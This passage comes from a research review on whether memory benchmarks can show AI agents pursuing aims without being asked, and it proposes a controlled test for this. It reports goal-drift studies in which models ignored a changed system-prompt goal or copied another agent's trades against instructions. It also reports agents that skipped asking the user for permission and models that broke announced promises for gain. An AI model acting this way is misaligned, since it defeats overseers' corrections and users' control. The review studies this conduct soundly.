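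All six existing memory designs made DeepSeek-Chat perform worse. They return passages that resemble the current situation, and a passage about an errand can resemble it long before the errand is due or long after the agent has done it. With plain search, DeepSeek-Chat's false alarms rose from 6.3 to 57.5 per 100 steps.

Zhao and Wu conclude that small models with their store surpass the published result for large ones, but the 65.1% that Gemma-E2B and Qwen3.5-4B pass is an average that includes small models. Neither reaches GPT-5.4's 79.1%, and Qwen3-8B scored well below the 71.9% it reached with PM-Bench's optional nudge when it used the store instead. DeepSeek-Chat's 82.9% is the only result above GPT-5.4's, but the 3.8-point difference is too small to mean much on one week of 81 tasks.

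The gains over the same model without a store are better evidence. DeepSeek-Chat missed none of the seven cross-day tasks with the store, but four without it. Gemma-E2B missed two instead of six, but it still failed seven of the nine changed tasks, which depend on the model to recognise the change. Zhao and Wu did not test the parts of their system separately, so the contribution of the code is unknown. They also designed the system's operations around the cancellations, reschedulings and hidden channels that PM-Bench tests, and they evaluated it on no other benchmark.

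### Pro-Memory

Pro-Memory, which Bei and colleagues introduced in November 2026, stores a goal without fixing the action in advance. It forms an intention from an explicit instruction or from evidence that the user needs something, and links the intention to the supporting messages. If a user asks an agent to share slides after approval, a later discussion of revisions is relevant to the request but doesn't satisfy its condition. The system should wait and share the slides when the approval arrives. For each intention it inspects, a language model decides whether to act, wait, look for missing information, or record that the goal has been met or withdrawn. A separate review can block an action that the evidence doesn't support.

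Pro-Memory scored between 0.70 and 0.76 on PM-Bench with five models, which averaged 0.48 without memory. With four of the models, it beat all six other memory methods tested, and with GLM-4.7 it came second. With the two Claude models, it used feedback from the benchmark's scorer after each simulated day, which the other methods did not receive. In repeated runs with three of the models, its average lead over the strongest competitor was 3.9 points with this feedback and 1.9 points without it.

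Much of the improvement came from reducing false alarms. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Pro-Memory raised the number of tasks done on time from 39 to 52 and cut false alarms from 46 to 6. Removing those 40 false alarms alone would have raised the score from 0.46 to about 0.60. The full system reached 0.73.

Bei and colleagues also tested a version of Pro-Memory that discarded every pending intention when a new event arrived. The score fell by only 2.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9 with Haiku, so over 90% of the gain over an agent without memory remained. The acting model could still reread earlier events in its context, and the rest of the system could still help it judge whether an action was due. Most of Pro-Memory's advantage on PM-Bench therefore comes from deciding well at each step, and very little comes from storing intentions between steps.

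PM-Bench doesn't test Pro-Memory's ability to form intentions from a user's needs, because its tasks come from instructions. ProactiveBench, where an agent watches someone write or code, comes closer to testing this. Pro-Memory's F1 on it averaged 0.72 over the five models, compared with 0.62 for the next-best method. A model trained to stand in for the user judged each offer of help and rejected about 39% of those Pro-Memory made when running on Sonnet. An offer can also respond to what the user is doing at that moment, so a system can score well without holding an intention over time.

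### Lists, alarms and aims

*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) gives a simpler example of software delivering a reminder without the model having to decide to recall it. Saha attached notes to triggers in a programming project, so that when the agent opened a certain file, the software showed it a warning about that file. In two runs, the warning appeared the first time the agent touched the file, with no false alarms. In a third run, the agent had the same notes and the tools to look them up, but nothing delivered them, and it never called the memory tools in 114 turns. That is only one run, and the agent completed the programming task anyway, so it may not have needed the notes.

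These results suggest that PM-Bench scores depend heavily on scheduling and monitoring. Gemma-E2B scored 4.2% in one run and 66.2% in another with the same weights. The difference came from software that kept the list of errands and narrowed down what could be due. Any attachment to the user's errands that came from the weights was the same in both runs, so a PM-Bench score is weak evidence of whether a model holds on to an aim.

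People also depend on lists and alarms, though, and are still thought to have intentions of their own. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on this practice, which it calls intention offloading. In one demanding task, people typically remembered 50–60% of their intentions unaided and 90–100% with reminders. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) notes that reminders can cut errors by a factor of ten or more. People cannot use such aids in standard laboratory tests, including Virtual Week, and Gilbert and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of how people fulfil their intentions. They also connect offloading with the philosophical view that thinking can extend into a person's tools. On that view, an agent and its intention store can count as one system that remembers.

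This is a good reason to give the whole system credit for doing its errands on time. It doesn't make the score better evidence of an aim, because reminders work no matter who sets them. *Prospective memory reminders* (Henry, Rendell and colleagues, 2012) found that reminders improved people's performance, with no difference between those initiated by participants and those from the experimenter. Someone who sets an alarm for their medicine has shown some concern about taking it, but someone whose nurse sets the alarm may take it just as reliably without having shown that concern. The Prospective Intention Store is like the nurse's alarm, because the developers' code runs at every step whatever the model would have chosen. PM-Bench's optional nudge is closer to setting one's own alarm, because the agent has to turn it on, although it learns of the option from its instructions.

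Virtual Week was not designed to measure concern either. Its players carry out errands that the experimenter gave them, and they can remember the imaginary medication without caring about it. PM-Bench has the same limit. In a version based on the half marathon, the runner might tell the agent to change the hotel booking when the organisers email a new date. The agent would get full marks for checking the email and choosing "Change the hotel booking" from the menu at the right step, whether it was pursuing the runner's aim of reaching the start line or only following the instruction.

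## What a test of spontaneous pursuit would need

Question answering is even worse than PM-Bench for showing whether an agent is pursuing an aim, because each question is an instruction to the agent.

### Why an answer cannot reveal an aim

The argument that a LongMemEval item can't detect a lasting aim has four steps:

1. The question gives the agent a task for that moment, which is to answer it.
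2. An agent with no lasting aim can do this task if it can find and read the evidence.
3. An agent that also holds an aim from an earlier session has the same task and the same evidence, so it gives the same answer.
4. The grader marks only the answer, so both agents get the same score.

LongMemEval doesn't test whether an assistant acts on a remembered goal without being asked. Suppose assistants A and B give identical answers to all 500 of its questions, and both agreed in March to help the runner get to the start line. In August, the runner asks each of them to rename the photographs in a folder and leaves it running for an hour with access to email and bookings. Assistant A renames the photographs and stops. Assistant B also looks up the race date in its notes, finds that the hotel is still booked for October, and writes to the runner about the mismatch.

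Someone who doesn't know which assistant they have could try to work it out from the score *s*. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(B \mid s)}{P(A \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid B)}{P(s \mid A)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

Both assistants are equally likely to get any given score, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Seeing the score therefore doesn't change the odds, whether it is 50% or 95%.

The third step is the most open to doubt. An agent that keeps returning to an aim might remember the related facts better, and its score would then be slight evidence that it does so. This effect can't occur in LongMemEval, because the assistant's side of the history is already written and the tested system never agreed to anything. A low score can still matter, since an agent that has forgotten the race date will have trouble acting on it.

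Other researchers draw similar distinctions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates episodic memory, which stores past observations, from task persistence, which lets a system pause and resume work, and recommends reporting each kind of persistence separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari for how firmly a system holds a purpose. A system that can restate its goal but is easily redirected reaches only level 1, one step above having no goal.

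### Five conditions

To separate assistant A from assistant B, a test would have to rule out the other explanations for B's behaviour. That requires five conditions.

The agent must have adopted the goal in an earlier session. If the user only mentioned a race, an assistant that later checks the hotel may just be responding helpfully to a fact it came across.

Nothing at test time may request the action or hint at the aim, because even a short hint can have a large effect. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models had to follow formatting instructions while doing another task, and they complied 67% to 87% of the time. Adding one sentence that told them to remember the instructions raised compliance to between 90% and 100%.

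This condition is hard to meet because a language model normally carries an aim from one session to the next as text, and somebody has to decide where that text goes. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a model writing programs in several steps and found an internal signal for the current step that lasted while the model wrote the code for it. They explain this as the model repeatedly rebuilding the signal by rereading the task in its prompt, rather than carrying it forward. When they changed what the relevant parts of the model read from the task description, the model switched to a different step. An aim that stays in the prompt therefore works much like a constantly repeated request. A stricter test would keep the agent's notes in a file that the agent can open but the software never inserts into the prompt, so that the test also measures whether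 the agent looks at them.

The agent also needs the freedom to act and something else worthwhile to do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, point out that a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" won't run again until the user writes. Its silence in the meantime is not evidence about its aims. Agents that can keep running often stop anyway. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that ran for tens of hours only because software responded to the end of each turn with a message telling them to continue doing whatever they wanted. A test can use such a message if the wording is the same in every run and doesn't mention the aim. Without other worthwhile work, an agent might return to an old aim only because its notes contain nothing else to do.

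Pursuit must require the agent to give something up, such as time for that other work. Otherwise, an agent could pass just by checking everything whenever it has nothing to lose. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) shows how much such a tradeoff can matter. Models announced a move in a game, and frontier models easily broke that promise when they could gain by making a different move. Each game lasted one round, so the paper doesn't test whether models keep promises over time.

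Finally, a control run must be identical except that the agent never took on the aim. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used this kind of control with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. One version of the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent reached the goal less often than in an otherwise identical grid with no key, which showed that the key had influenced it.

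### Goal-drift experiments

The closest established measurements come from research on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then received news articles and emails in favour of a competing goal, such as profit, but no direct instruction to change. The two goals required different stocks.

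If *φ*<sub>e</sub> is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, and *φ*<sub>b</sub> is the same share in a baseline run without the pressure, then

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2. Drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with profit as the assigned goal and a plain prompt, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with emissions as the goal. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift for every model.

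In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, notice when the fund had reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell those it already held. Arike and colleagues found weak evidence that agents drift by imitating their own earlier actions. Filling the context with a repeated token caused little drift, but replacing the agent's past replies with nonsense caused more.

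These experiments meet the first and fourth conditions. The agent has a goal from the start, and pursuing it means giving up the rewards of the other goal. But the goal and the instruction to switch back to it stay in the system prompt throughout. The baseline agent has the goal too, so the score measures how far pressure moves an agent, not how much of its behaviour the goal causes. An agent that would buy low-emission stocks without any instruction would show no drift, just like one that bought them because of its goal.

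*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Under pressure alone, all except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. When they took over a fund from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

In one of their experiments, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to replace profit with emissions as the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before replying usually switched. The models that continued may have retained the original goal, but they may also have been influenced by the emails and news in the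 second phase, which argued for profit, or by the 15 steps of profitable trades in their context. Qwen3-235B in particular may have been imitating its history, since it had copied another agent's trades against its own instructions in the takeover test. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the model the same trades and messages in a history where it had never had the profit goal.

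### Promises, notes and idle agents

Two tests from the autumn of 2026 come close in other ways. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a simulated workplace chat. A colleague asks it to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the agent promises to do so. Unrelated messages follow, and after a short or long gap the software announces that the condition holds. The agent gets a turn after every message and can always choose to wait, and nobody asks it to keep the promise.

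The six models failed to keep the promise in 8% to 64% of runs when nobody cancelled it and the agent had no policy about cancellations. Some of these failures occurred because the request left out the text the agent was supposed to post, and several models sensibly asked for it. Qwen3.5-9B kept 92% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, but it also carried out 69% of those that the colleague had directly cancelled, so much of its apparent reliability must come from reacting to the announcement. The larger gpt-6.1-sol kept 83% of the uncancelled promises and carried out none of the cancelled ones, so it was tracking whether it still owed the action.

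However, the announcement includes the condition from the promise, which gives the agent a strong hint. The agent also gives up nothing by keeping the promise. The cancelled promises are only a partial control because the original request remains in the history. Finally, the researchers wrote the promise and inserted it as the agent's message.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) included the missing control. In one experiment, a user told an agent to prioritise speed during a minor coding chore, and the agent wrote a note about it. The software then loaded the note into a new session with a different, high-stakes task. An automatic judge classified 77% to 99% of the notes as lasting goals, depending on the model. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the original chore.

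These notes changed later behaviour. On tasks where the agent should have asked the user before proceeding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking in over half of the runs with a note and in fewer than 1% of those without any memory. An aim from one session can therefore affect a later session in which nobody has asked for it. But the software put the note in the prompt, and the aim only changed how the agent did an assigned task. Pursuing speed also saved the agent effort. It would be stronger evidence of spontaneous pursuit if an agent returned to an old aim even when doing so hindered its current work.

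Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Six models each had three runs of ten cycles, with memory that lasted across cycles. In 7 of the 18 runs, the agent set up a project and continued it. One o3 agent outlined ideas about ant colonies, then designed an algorithm, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. It chose this aim itself, but in each cycle it received its full history and a note from the previous cycle, and it had no competing work.

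The table compares these experiments with the memory benchmarks. If a test gives the agent no aim, the other columns refer to the old fact or remark that the test uses.

| Test | Aim taken on earlier | No request or hint | Free to act or do other work | Pursuit has a cost | Control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Session Chat | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| LoCoMo, LongMemEval and similar questions | No | No | No | No | Rarely |
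| MemoryArena | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| LoCoMo-Plus | No | Partly | No | No | Human check |
| TriggerBench | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| PM-Bench | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Goal drift, Arike and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Changed goal, Menon and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Promises, Wei and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Speed notes, Liang and colleagues | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
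| Idle agents, Szeider | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |

None of the tests in these eleven rows meets all five conditions, though one that does could exist elsewhere in this fast-growing literature. A review from August 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), found that testing still lacks a general criterion for goal drift or goal maintenance. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) proposes one, requiring a system to keep its declared objectives across topics and sessions until it completes or revises them, but it is a conceptual framework, not an experiment. *Push Your Agent* (2026) uses a similar term, "quantitative goal persistence", to mean something different: completing an assigned amount of work within one task.

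### The race as a test item

A version of the half marathon example can meet the conditions. In March, the runner tells the agent about the race on 11 October and asks for help getting to the start line. The agent agrees in its own words and can write notes. The runner books a hotel for 10 October without telling the agent. In June, the runner mentions that the race has moved to 15 November.

On 20 August, the user asks the agent to compare replacements for the broken dishwasher and then goes out for the day. The agent may make up to 40 tool calls, and the user wants it to compare as many models as that allows. It can also open its notes, the user's email and a folder of bookings. Nothing in the August session mentions running, travel or the autumn, and the calendar has no entry for the race. If the agent stops early, the software sends only "You may continue".

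Checking the hotel would take about three calls: one to read the notes, one to open the booking and one to write to the user. The agent would otherwise use those calls on the dishwashers. It passes if it finds the wrong date and tells the user. It shouldn't change the booking, because the user hasn't authorised that.

In the control run, the user mentions the race in March but doesn't ask for help, and the agent agrees to nothing. Both runs contain the same dates and hotel booking. The researchers wait until each run ends, so that their questions can't act as hints, and then ask a copy of the agent when the race is and what, if anything, it agreed to do.

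| Agent agreed to help | Agent never agreed | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Often checks the hotel | Rarely checks | The earlier agreement led the agent to act, which is evidence of spontaneous pursuit |
| Often checks | Often checks | The agent tends to check bookings or act on any useful fact, with or without an aim |
| Rarely checks, but recalls the race and the agreement | Rarely checks | The agent remembered the aim and did not pursue it in this situation |
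| Rarely checks and has forgotten the race or the agreement | Rarely checks | Memory failed, so the run says little about pursuit |

The measure is the difference between the two rates. If agents checked the hotel in 30 of 100 runs with the agreement and 10 of 100 without it, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5. Researchers would need many different aims as well as many runs, or the result might depend on something peculiar to races and hotels. They could also vary the number of calls needed to check. An agent that checks when this takes three calls but not when it takes 20 gives the aim some weight, though less than it gives the dishwashers.

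Even a clear difference would be evidence only about the agent's behaviour, not about what inside the agent produced it or whether the agent cares about the race.

### Objections

Answering a question is an action, but question answering only tests whether an agent acts on a request in front of it. An answer could still contain a sign of a lasting aim. For example, an assistant asked for the race date might reply "15 November, and your hotel is still booked for October". Researchers could count such additions in transcripts, although the user has already brought up the race. LongMemEval's score does not include them.

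If "spontaneous pursuit" means using an old remark without being asked about it, then TriggerBench and LoCoMo-Plus both test it. In TriggerBench, for example, the model gives a reminder that the user didn't ask for. The narrower definition requires an aim that the agent took on, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote scenarios in which the user delegates nothing to the model. Their variant in which the user asks in advance for a reminder does give the model something to carry forward. But the user's next message still contains the trigger and the model has to reply at that moment, whereas Assistant B had to choose when to act as well as what to do.

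A third objection is that these benchmarks were built to improve assistants, so they don't need to measure agency. That is fair. Wu and colleagues designed LongMemEval to test the memory of chat assistants, and it is no worse for leaving agency out. The problem arises only when someone uses a memory score to support a claim about aims. Testing such claims directly matters in practice because people will rely on agents to do what they agreed to do. It also matters for safety. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent that secretly pursues a harmful goal is more dangerous if it can hold on to that goal for a long time.

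A chatbot that only answers questions might behave like assistant B if it had the tools and the time, so the lack of a test doesn't show that it lacks the disposition. *OpenLife* (2026) shows that inactivity is hard to interpret even when agents run continuously. Its six agents started little on their own, but the software's default prompt described them as having no independent goals and encouraged them to stay silent when idle. If an agent never checked the hotel in 300 independent runs of the race item, its true rate of checking would probably be below 1%, but only for that prompt, those tools and that aim.
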